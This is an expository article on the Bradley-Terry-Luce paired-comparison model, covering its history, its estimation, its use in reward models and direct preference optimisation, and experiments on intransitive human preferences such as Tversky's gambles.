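# The Bradley-Terry-Luce model and models of intransitive or irrational human preference

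## What is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model?

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is a statistical model of choices between two options at a time. It gives each option one positive number, its strength, and sets the odds of choosing one option over another equal to the ratio of their strengths. Statisticians have applied it to chess results, taste tests and consumer surveys. AI developers now use it to turn people's judgments of AI outputs into scores, then train the AI to produce outputs that score higher.

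People often find it hard to rate how good something is with a number, but easy to pick the better of two options. The statistician Ralph Bradley, after whom the model is partly named, came to the subject through food tasting, where the senses tire quickly. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recommended using small sets for judgments of taste, smell, colour or sound, and a pair is the smallest possible set. But pairwise choices don't directly give a scale. Counting wins is enough to rank the players in a round-robin tournament, where every pair meets equally often. When some pairs are compared more often than others, an option's wins also depend on which options it was compared with and how many times. A ranking by wins also doesn't show how far apart two neighbouring options are.

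The BTL model assumes that every option has a position on one hidden scale, and that the distance between two options determines the probability of choosing each. Some choices may not reflect such a scale. A person's preferences can form a cycle or depend on how the options are presented, and different people can want different things. The usual fitting procedure still produces scores in these cases, but their meaning is much less clear.

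### Strengths, scores and odds

Write a and b for the strengths of options A and B. The model is

P(A over B) = a / (a + b).

The probability of the opposite choice is b / (a + b), so the odds of A over B are a/b. The second common form replaces each strength with its natural logarithm, which is the option's score: s_A = log a and s_B = log b. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by a gives 1 / (1 + b/a), and b/a is the same number as e^−(s_A − s_B). Hence

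P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1. If p is the probability of choosing A, the score difference is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the logistic form by default, partly because a score can be any number while a strength has to be positive.

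If options A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the model gives A over B a probability of 4/6 and B over C a probability of 2/3, both 0.667. It gives A over C a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. Odds multiply along a chain of options, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C give odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, which is a probability of 0.8. Differences in score, the natural logarithm of strength, add instead. The scores are 1.386, 0.693 and 0, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C are each 0.693, and the gap from A to C is their sum, 1.386.

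The assumption that odds multiply in this way is a strong claim about choosers, since the odds between A and B and between B and C then determine the odds between A and C, even if nobody has compared those two. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retells I. J. Good's 1955 argument that if this holds for every three options, the choice probabilities must follow the BTL formula.

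### From counts to scores

In practice, the strengths are unknown and have to be estimated from recorded choices, usually by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of each recorded choice. Assuming the choices are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the entire record, called the likelihood. The fitted strengths are the ones that maximize the likelihood.

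Bradley illustrated the method with 372 taste comparisons among four recipes for one product. Nobody compared recipe 3 with recipe 4. In the last column below, recipe 1's score is set to zero.

| Recipe | Comparisons | Times chosen | Fitted strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 0.519 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 0.229 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 0.143 | 0.28 |

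Recipe 1 has the second-highest number of wins but the lowest strength. It won 66 times because it appeared more than twice as often as recipes 3 and 4. Under the fitted model, the chance that a taster would choose recipe 3 over recipe 4, the missing pair, is 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or about 62 percent.

Finding the strengths takes repeated rounds of calculation because no formula gives them in one step. In each round, an option's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each opponent's term is the number of comparisons between the two options divided by the sum of their current strengths. The new strengths are then rescaled to add up to 1. Bradley started all four recipes at 0.25, and after one round the strengths were 0.137, 0.409, 0.250 and 0.204. According to Bradley, about ten rounds usually give four correct decimals.

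Once the loop settles, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Under the fitted strengths, recipe 1 should win 24.1 times against recipe 2, 17.3 times against recipe 3 and 24.5 times against recipe 4. Tasters chose it 28, 15 and 23 times. The individual counts differ a little, but both sets total 66 after rounding. A formal test of the whole table gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model here, and he reported that it usually fitted well in his work on food and consumer products.

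Given how often each pair of options was compared, the fitted strengths depend only on each option's total wins. A drawback is that the fit ignores the direction of a cycle. If a record contains one choice of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A, reversing all three reverses the cycle but leaves every option with the same number of wins, so the fitted strengths stay the same.

An option that wins all its comparisons has no finite score, because raising its score always makes the observed results more probable. Fang and colleagues describe a penalty on extreme scores as one remedy. The data also fix scores only up to an added constant. The model's probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, just as strengths of 400, 200 and 100 give the same predictions as 4, 2 and 1. An analyst therefore has to choose a convention, such as strengths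 that add up to 1 or scores that add up to zero. Because the zero point is a convention, the sign of a score doesn't show whether an option is good or worthless. Scores from two separate fits have no common zero unless some comparisons link the two sets of options.

### Thurstone, Zermelo, Bradley, Terry and Luce

The hidden scale came from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone observed that a person who judges the same pair on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He inferred that the impression made by an object, such as a handwriting specimen or a lifted weight, fluctuates, and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at the time. He defined his scale so that the impressions of any one object follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. The BTL model uses the logistic curve instead, which changes the predicted probabilities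 very little. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.667, then A beats C with probability 0.806 under the simplest version of Thurstone's law and 0.8 under BTL.

At almost the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the BTL formula itself in a paper on chess, which some authors date to 1928 and others to 1929. He wanted to rate players in tournaments where not every pair had met equally often, so he chose the ratings that made the actual results most probable. He tried the method on the New York Masters' Tournament of 1924. Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. He suspects that the researchers who revived it did not know of Zermelo, since they never cited him. The Elo ratings of modern chess are based on the same formula.

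Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose names the model carries, rediscovered it in 1952 as a tool for experiments that have no natural measuring instrument. They added tables and significance tests that made it usable.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the model to choices among more than two options. His choice axiom implies that the probability of choosing an option from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, a chooser offered all three picks A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. A is still twice as likely to be chosen as B, as when only those two are offered. Luce argued for the axiom by imagining a choice in two stages, first of a shortlist and then of an option from it. A shortlist of A and B contains the final choice with probability 6/7, and A is then chosen from it with probability 4/6.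 The product is 4/7, the same as the probability of choosing A directly. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce claimed this only for simple decisions and expected the stages to matter in complex ones. The same rule yields full rankings if the chooser picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what is left, and so on.

### Reward models and training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model using people's comparisons of its outputs. Annotators see a prompt and two outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores an output given its prompt. Under BTL, the probability that an annotator prefers one output to the other is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Developers fit the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the annotators' recorded choices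 as probable as possible. Finally, they train the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The data differ greatly from Bradley's taste test. According to the survey by Fang and colleagues, one public dataset of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness contains about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 outputs, so each output appears once. Fitting a separate score to each output would be useless here, because every winner would be unbeaten and its score would grow without limit. A network avoids this by learning one function that scores all outputs, including those no annotator saw. But annotators compare only outputs for the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Adding a different number to the scores for each prompt would not change any predicted choice.

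Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that freedom to do without a separate reward model. The goal of the last training stage is a high average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the starting model. The best possible AI model for this goal gives each output a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(score/β). Solving for the score gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the best model's probability to the starting model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels in the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the scaled log ratios into the logistic formula in place of the scores, and train the AI model directly to make the annotators' choices probable. The formula for those choices is still BTL, so if people do not choose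 that way, the mistake affects this AI model too.

### Error, cycles, bias and disagreement

Recorded choices can be inconsistent with any single ranking for four different reasons. The BTL probabilities describe only one of them, random error. For example, a shopper who slightly prefers one brand of coffee sometimes picks the other, with no pattern to the errors. With more comparisons, these errors average out and the fitted scores get closer to the true ones.

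Collecting more choices does not average out cyclic preferences. Someone looking for a flat may choose A over B because it is cheaper, B over C because it is larger, and C over A because it is nearer to work, and would make the same choices again next week. No strengths in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model can reproduce this, because A's strength would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's.

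Systematic bias occurs when something other than the worth of the options pushes choices in one direction. For example, some tasters favour whichever wine comes first. If the host always pours the same bottle first, that wine's fitted score includes the effect of the pouring order, and more tastings in that order only make the wrong score more precise. A known bias is easier to handle because the model can include a term for it. Glickman notes that this has become standard for the advantage of the white pieces in chess, which is also an order effect.

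People can disagree without any of them being mistaken or inconsistent. If one person in a household always wants the window open at night and another always wants it shut, their pooled choices split evenly, just like those of one person who can't decide. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains a small example. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the meat from diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20, which suggests mild preferences at most. The judges' separate results showed a large effect, which Bradley attributed to their disagreement. Thurstone had recognized this problem in 1927. His law strictly covered one observer who judges the same pairs many times, but he thought it safe to extend it to a group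 of people who judge each pair once, unless the group was "split in some curious way", as the two pork judges were.

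## What does the model assume about people?

The formula a / (a + b) rests on several assumptions about choosers, and people can violate one while satisfying the rest. Every option has a single score. These scores determine the odds for every pair, so the odds of A over B and of B over C determine the odds of A over C. The randomness in people's choices has the same shape and size for every pair. Each judgment is independent of the others, and all choosers share the same scores. For choices among three or more options, the model also assumes that the other options don't affect the odds between any two.

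### One score per option

In the BTL model, an option has the same score whatever it is compared with, and the probability of choosing it over another option depends only on the difference between their scores. The model therefore assumes that people don't judge some pairs by one feature and other pairs by another.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example of a buyer choosing between pairs of cars. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and they rank in the same order for comfort. If one car in a pair goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre, the buyer always takes it. Otherwise the buyer goes by comfort, with some randomness. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, but always picks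 car 2 over car 4 because it goes 12 kilometres further.

No four scores can produce these probabilities. The buyer favours car 1 over car 2 more reliably than car 3 over car 4, so s₁ − s₂ must be larger than s₃ − s₄. Adding s₂ − s₃ to both sides shows that s₁ − s₃ must be larger than s₂ − s₄. The buyer should then pick car 1 over car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 over car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. (BTL never gives a probability of exactly 1 with finite scores, but replacing the 1 with 0.99 would cause the same contradiction.) The contradiction arises in any model where a larger difference in score never makes the higher-scoring option less likely to win, so replacing the logistic function with another S-shaped curve wouldn't remove it.

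In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people compare two things by giving each a private score and picking the higher. They converted people's numerical ratings into pairwise choices and compared these with choices that people had made directly. The two sets differed by more than chance would explain. This counts against the idea that people compare two things by rating each and subtracting, but it doesn't refute the hidden scale, since people may add other errors when they write down a number.

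### Odds that agree around a loop

Take three options whose pairwise probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, and write L(A,B) for the log odds of choosing A over B. The cycle sum is

L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A).

BTL scores that reproduce all three probabilities exist if and only if the cycle sum is zero.

For the "only if" part, suppose the scores exist. The cycle sum is then (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A), which is zero because every score cancels.

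For the "if" part, we assume the cycle sum is zero and construct the scores. We set s_C = 0, s_A = L(A,C) and s_B = L(B,C), which gives the right log odds for both pairs that include C. The score difference between A and B is L(A,C) − L(B,C). Because L(A,C) = −L(C,A) and the cycle sum is zero, L(A,C) = L(A,B) + L(B,C). The score difference is therefore L(A,B), as required.

The same construction works for any number of options if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. This condition quickly becomes more restrictive as options are added. Ten options form 45 pairs but have only nine independent score differences, so nine suitably chosen probabilities determine the other 36. Odds that meet the condition behave like exchange rates without fees, where changing pounds into euros, euros into yen and yen back into pounds returns the original amount. Hamilton and colleagues cite a description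 of the condition as "arbitrage free".

An equivalent form of the condition uses probabilities instead of logarithms:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

The left side is the probability that three independent choices form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability of a cycle in the other direction. Neither side is zero, so people can choose in a cycle under the BTL model. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, someone who answers each of the three questions once will choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, which is 4/45. The reverse cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, also 4/45, so about 18 percent of such sets of three answers contain a cycle by chance. The model does rule out cyclic probabilities, where A over B, B over C and C over A are each more likely than not, and it rules out cycles being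 more common in one direction than in the other.

This second restriction excludes many patterns that contain no cycle. Suppose people choose A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9 and A over C with probability 0.6. The ranking is A, B, C. But the model multiplies the 9 to 1 odds for each of the first two pairs, so it requires odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 0.988. The actual odds are 1.5 to 1, and the cycle sum is 2.197 + 2.197 − 0.405, or about 3.99.

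If the probabilities for the same three pairs are instead 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, people usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with odds of 2 to 1, so the probabilities form a cycle. The cycle sum is three times 0.693, or 2.08, about half the sum for the earlier pattern, which has no cycle. A nonzero cycle sum therefore shows that BTL is wrong for these options, but does not show that preferences are cyclic.

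The standard fit uses only total wins, so it ignores the direction of a cycle. Hamilton and colleagues retell Bühlmann and Huber's 1963 argument that total wins capture everything the data can show about the strengths only if BTL holds. If they do, reversing a cycle in the record must leave its probability unchanged. The log-odds around any cycle must then sum to zero, which is the condition BTL imposes.

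Checking the condition requires comparisons that form a loop. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) points out that many experiments in economics and psychology compare each option only with one fixed reference option. These comparisons form no loops, so BTL fits any result perfectly, and the fit is not evidence for the model. Data with only one pair of AI outputs for each prompt have no loops either.

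When the compared pairs form a loop, BTL can be checked by multiplying odds. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reproduces the answers of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who said which of two foreign universities they would prefer for a semester abroad. Leaving out students with no preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91, Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59, and London beat Milan by 221 to 56. The first two results give odds of 2.04 and 2.05, so BTL predicts odds of 4.19 for London over Milan. The actual odds were 3.95. The cycle sum is about 0.06, well within chance variation for so few students, so BTL describes these three pairs very well.

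### Noise of one shape and one size

In a random utility model, people are inconsistent because each option's utility is its score plus a random part, and they choose the option with the highest total. BTL follows if the random parts are independent draws from the Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of a draw below x is e^(−e^(−x)).

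In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) credits the result to Holman and Marley and gives a short proof that turns the choice into a race. A Gumbel draw has the same distribution as −log Y, where Y is the waiting time for an event that happens at random at an average rate of one per unit of time. If option A has strength a and score log a, its utility is log a − log Y_A, which equals −log(Y_A / a). The option with the highest utility is therefore the one whose waiting time, divided by its strength, is shortest. Dividing a waiting time by a makes the event a times as frequent, so the choice between A and B is a race between two random events whose rates are the options' strengths, a and b.

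The probability density of A's event happening at time t is a·e^(−at), and the probability that B's event has not happened by then is e^(−bt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives

P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ a·e^(−at)·e^(−bt) dt = a / (a + b).

A third option with strength c contributes another factor, e^(−ct), and the probability of choosing the option with strength a becomes a / (a + b + c), which is Luce's rule for three options.

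Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that could make Gumbel noise psychologically plausible. Thompson and Singh supposed that an object produces many small stimuli. If the overall sensation is the average of these stimuli, it follows a normal curve, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest single stimulus, it follows a Gumbel curve for many common kinds of stimuli, which leads to BTL.

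*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* shows how close BTL and Thurstone's model are by placing both in a family of models based on point-scoring contests. Two players score at random, each at a steady rate, and the first to reach r points wins. When r is 1, the first point decides the contest and the model is BTL. As r grows, the model approaches Thurstone's.

Researchers can rarely tell these models apart using choice data. Yellott also discusses a model that Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which the distribution of the difference between the two noise terms has a sharper peak than the logistic distribution. The table shows the probability each model predicts that A beats C when A beats B and B beats C with the same probability.

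| A over B and B over C, each | A over C under BTL | Under Thurstone's normal noise | Under Dawkins's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

In the middle row, an experimenter who knew the other two probabilities exactly would still need nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C before the gap between the BTL and Thurstone predictions reached two standard errors. According to Yellott, all three models fitted Dawkins's large set of pairwise data very well. The models differ more when the options are very unequal. In the last row, C beats A about once in 82 comparisons under BTL and about once in 190 under Thurstone's model.

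A good fit also can't show that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott proved that some strange distributions give exactly the same pairwise probabilities as Gumbel noise, because only the difference between two noise terms affects a choice between two options. Choices from sets of three can show that the noise is Gumbel if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, because only Gumbel noise then gives Luce's rule. Without independence, even larger sets don't identify the noise, since a good mood that raises every option's utility by the same amount leaves all choices unchanged.

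The formula can even be derived without a theory of how people choose. Hamilton and colleagues show that it maximises entropy, a measure of uncertainty, among all sets of probabilities under which each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. On this view, BTL summarises the win totals while assuming as little else as possible, including about what produced them.

The size of the noise matters more than its shape. If the noise doubles in every comparison, BTL still holds, but the fitted scores are half as far apart. Odds of 2 to 1 fall to 1.41 to 1, which lowers the probability of choosing the higher-scored option from 67 to 59 percent. A score difference therefore measures a difference in value relative to the noise, so the same difference in value can produce a smaller score gap in a careless group than in a careful one.

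BTL cannot represent noise that varies from pair to pair. For example, someone might choose a weekend in Rome over a weekend in Lisbon half the time. Offered Rome with or without a free breakfast, the same person takes the breakfast 99 times out of 100. BTL then predicts that the person will also choose Rome with breakfast over Lisbon 99 times out of 100, but 52 is more realistic. The breakfast adds little value, but that value is easy to see when everything else is equal. BTL has no separate term for how difficult a comparison is, so in the model a near-certain choice always implies a large difference in worth.

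### Independent judgments and shared scores

The usual fit assumes that, once the scores are known, one choice gives no information about another. Cattelan notes that this assumption is safe when a different person makes each comparison, but doubtful when one person makes several. For example, each of the Vienna students was asked to compare all 15 pairs of universities.

Independence can fail even when every pairwise probability agrees with BTL. Suppose there are three options, and in every pair people choose each option half the time. If the judgments are independent, on average one quarter of people who answer all three questions will produce a cycle. But if each person first settles on a random ranking and answers from it, nobody will. The pairwise totals are the same on average in both cases, so distinguishing them requires records of each person's answers.

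Dependence also makes the data look more precise than they are. If 1,000 separate people split 600 to 400 between two options, the standard error of the 60 percent is about 1.5 percentage points. If the 1,000 choices come from 100 people who each gave the same answer ten times, there are only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error is about 4.9 points, but the usual calculation would still give 1.5. One remedy Cattelan reviews is to add to the model random terms that link a person's judgments about the same option.

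Pooling choices from many people adds the assumption that they all have the same scores. Suppose half the choosers favour A over B and B over C with odds of 9 to 1 each, and so favour A over C with odds of 81 to 1, while the other half have no preference. Each person's choices fit BTL. Together, they choose A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 70 percent and A over C about 74 percent. From the first two figures, BTL would predict 84 percent for the third. Pooled choices can still fit BTL when people differ. The students in Vienna surely wanted different things, but their pooled answers on London, Paris and Milan agreed with the model.

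### Luce's axiom and larger menus

Luce's choice axiom generalizes his two-stage argument. The probability of choosing A from the full menu must equal the probability of choosing one of a smaller set of options that includes A from that menu, multiplied by the probability of choosing A when only the smaller set is offered.

BTL follows in one step. Write p(A) and p(B) for the probabilities of choosing A and B from the full menu, and take the pair A and B as the smaller menu. The axiom states that

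p(A) = P(A over B) × (p(A) + p(B)).

Dividing by the bracket gives P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). This is the BTL formula, where each option's strength is its probability of being chosen from the full menu.

Under the same equation, the odds between A and B are p(A) to p(B) on every menu that contains both. Adding or removing other options therefore leaves these odds unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that the equation and this property are equivalent as long as people choose each option on a menu at least some of the time.

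The axiom places no restriction on data that contain only pairs, because a pair contains no smaller menu that offers a choice. With larger menus, it can fail even if no three options have all been compared with one another in pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm consider choices from a menu of A, B and C, together with comparisons of each of the three with D. Suppose people choose A over D 70 percent of the time and B over D 60 percent of the time. A's strength must then be about 1.56 times B's. If people offered A, B and C choose B 40 percent of the time and A only 30 percent, no strengths can explain both these choices and the comparisons with D, although nobody chose between A and B alone.

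Yellott showed that if the noise is independent and identically distributed, a weaker and more plausible condition is enough to imply Luce's axiom. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses one from a menu with ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies, and Gumbel noise implies Luce's axiom. The axiom is stronger than Yellott's condition because it also fixes the odds between options when only some of them have copies or close substitutes. In real choices, those odds often shift.

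### From BTL to weak stochastic transitivity

BTL is the strictest in a series of models, each of which allows every pattern the previous one allows and more. The next model keeps one score per option but replaces the logistic function with any increasing function of the score difference that gives the two options probabilities adding up to 1. Thurstone's model with equal noise is one example. The series continues with three looser conditions that don't involve scores. Each applies when people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time.

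- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** the probability of A over C is at least as high as the larger of the other two.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** the probability of A over C is at least as high as the smaller of the other two.
- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** the probability of A over C is at least one half.

A model that gives each option one score, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability with an increasing function, always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps, so the probability of choosing A over C is at least as high as that of choosing A over B or B over C. But choices can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even when no scores fit them, as the car buyer's do. Rastogi and colleagues describe the whole sequence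 of models, which ends with those that place no restriction on the probabilities.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle sum | Strictest condition that the pattern meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0 | BTL |
| 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.911 | −0.13 | Increasing function of score differences |
| 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 1.66 | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 3.99 | Weak stochastic transitivity |
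| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.08 | None: the probabilities form a cycle |

If A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 90 percent of the time, and A beats C only 60 percent of the time, the choices fail both the moderate and the strong condition. A different noise curve would not be enough to fit them, because any model with a single score for each option and an increasing function would have A beat C at least 90 percent of the time. The weekend trips satisfy the moderate condition but not the strong one, since Rome with breakfast beats Rome 99 percent of the time, Rome ties with Lisbon, and Rome with breakfast beats Lisbon 52 percent of the time.

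Some evidence suggests that people often violate the strict models while satisfying strong stochastic transitivity. Shah and colleagues cite several experiments with this result, and quote a 1997 study that rejected every specific noise curve it tested but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held.

The strong condition is also useful in estimation. Shah and colleagues studied how well an analyst can estimate all the probabilities when people compare every pair of n options once. If the analyst assumes only strong stochastic transitivity, the smallest achievable average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, nearly the same rate as for BTL or Thurstone's model. The method that achieves this must search all possible rankings, which is impractical for long lists, and the faster general methods they examined are less accurate in the worst case. If the analyst assumes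 only moderate or weak stochastic transitivity, the worst-case error is nearly as large as with no assumption at all.

Not every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but a model does if its noise terms are independent and identically distributed. The difference between two noise terms then has the same distribution for every pair, so the choice probability is an increasing function of the score difference.

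Noise that is independent but larger for some options can break the strong condition. Let A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 0 and −1, with normal noise of variance 1 for A and B and variance 24 for C, perhaps because C is unfamiliar. A beats B with probability 0.92, and B beats C with probability 0.58. The gap in average utility is larger between A and C than between A and B, but C's utility varies so much that A beats C with probability only 0.73.

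If the noise terms depend on one another, even the weak condition can fail. For example, a diner may be equally likely to be in any of three moods. She ranks the dishes A > B > C in the first, B > C > A in the second, and C > A > B in the third. She therefore prefers A to B in two of the three moods, and likewise B to C and C to A. These are the cyclic probabilities in the last row of the table, even though her preferences are transitive in each mood.

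## Do individual people have intransitive preferences, and is that irrational?

A diner whose ranking of dishes depends on her mood can choose in a cycle over many evenings, although on any single evening she could put the dishes in order. A second diner might like A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A every evening. If she sometimes slips when ordering, the totals of her choices can look exactly like the first diner's. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about whether people like the second diner exist, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether their preferences would be irrational.

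### Five gambles and eight students

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce preference cycles. He designed five gambles in which, at each step, the prize falls slightly and the chance of winning rises slightly.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
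| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Participants could see exactly how much two prizes differed, but a difference of 1/24 between two discs was hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table and the better chance when they were far apart. Someone who does this chooses a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

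Tversky first looked for people who chose this way. In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair, and three times between a and e. He kept the eight who mostly took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but still preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and made 20 choices for each of the ten pairs. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end, each participant played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

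Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. Participant 1, for example, chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but a over e only 15 percent. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five participants. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted, whereas random errors should produce about as many cycles in each direction.

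The participants had not noticed that their choices were intransitive. One explained in an interview that he chose the option with the higher prize when the difference in probability was small, and the option with the higher probability when the difference was large. Asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students passed a similar screening and then judged five new applicants. Tversky had spaced the applicants' scores for each student according to how large a difference in ability that student tended to ignore. About 31 percent of the triples were cyclic,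 compared with the 20 percent he would have expected under weak stochastic transitivity. When one student was shown his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

Because of the screening, neither experiment shows how common cycles are. Cycles also depend on the spacing of the options. When another 36 students took the screening test, 13 met the criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did after Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 after he cut the steps in prize from 25 cents to 10. He claimed only that some people choose in predictable cycles when an experimenter sets up the options in the right way.

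### A ranking that changes from day to day

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that even this claim went too far. They imagine a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his adviser two places to meet. She chooses the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) in 20 out of 30 cases, and chooses the library over the coffee shop (C) and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often. Jim begins to doubt her rationality, but she always picks the nearer place. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the meeting places rank A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays.

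Like the diner, the adviser ranks the options every time she chooses. But Tversky counted a person as preferring one option to another if they chose it more than half the time, and by that test the adviser's preferences form a cycle.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different model, in which a person has a strict ranking of the options each time they answer and chooses according to it without error. The ranking may differ from one answer to the next, and the model does not restrict how often each ranking occurs.

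This model still rules some choice frequencies out. Take the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A strict ranking can't make all three true, because that would be a cycle, and can't make all three false, because that would be the reverse cycle. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each make two of the statements true, and the other three rankings make one true. If a person has one of the first three rankings for a share q of the time, the average number of true statements is 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. This average is also the sum of the three choice probabilities, so

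1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle condition. The adviser's ranking always makes two statements true, so her sum is exactly 2, the highest the condition allows. A person whose choices always followed the same cycle would have a sum of 3, or 0 if the cycle were reversed.

The triangle condition and weak stochastic transitivity can each hold without the other. The adviser satisfies the first and violates the second. Jim considers switching to another adviser, who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle condition, because 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 is 2.1, which is more than 2. If the second adviser always chose by a ranking, even one that changed between choices, B would rank above A at most 10 percent of the time and C above B at most 10 percent,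 so A would have to rank above C at least 80 percent of the time. BTL always satisfies the triangle condition because it is a random utility model, in which each set of random draws puts the options in some order.

The derivation assumes that the ranking does not depend on which question comes up. If Jim offered the choice between A and B only on Mondays and Fridays, between B and C only on Mondays and Wednesdays, and between C and A only on Wednesdays and Fridays, his adviser would choose in a perfect cycle and the sum would be 3. Experimenters shuffle their questions partly to avoid this.

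### Testing the triangle condition

Five gambles form ten triples, and the triangle condition sets an upper and a lower limit for each. If a person's choice probabilities satisfy all 20 limits, some mixture of rankings can produce them. With six or more options, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

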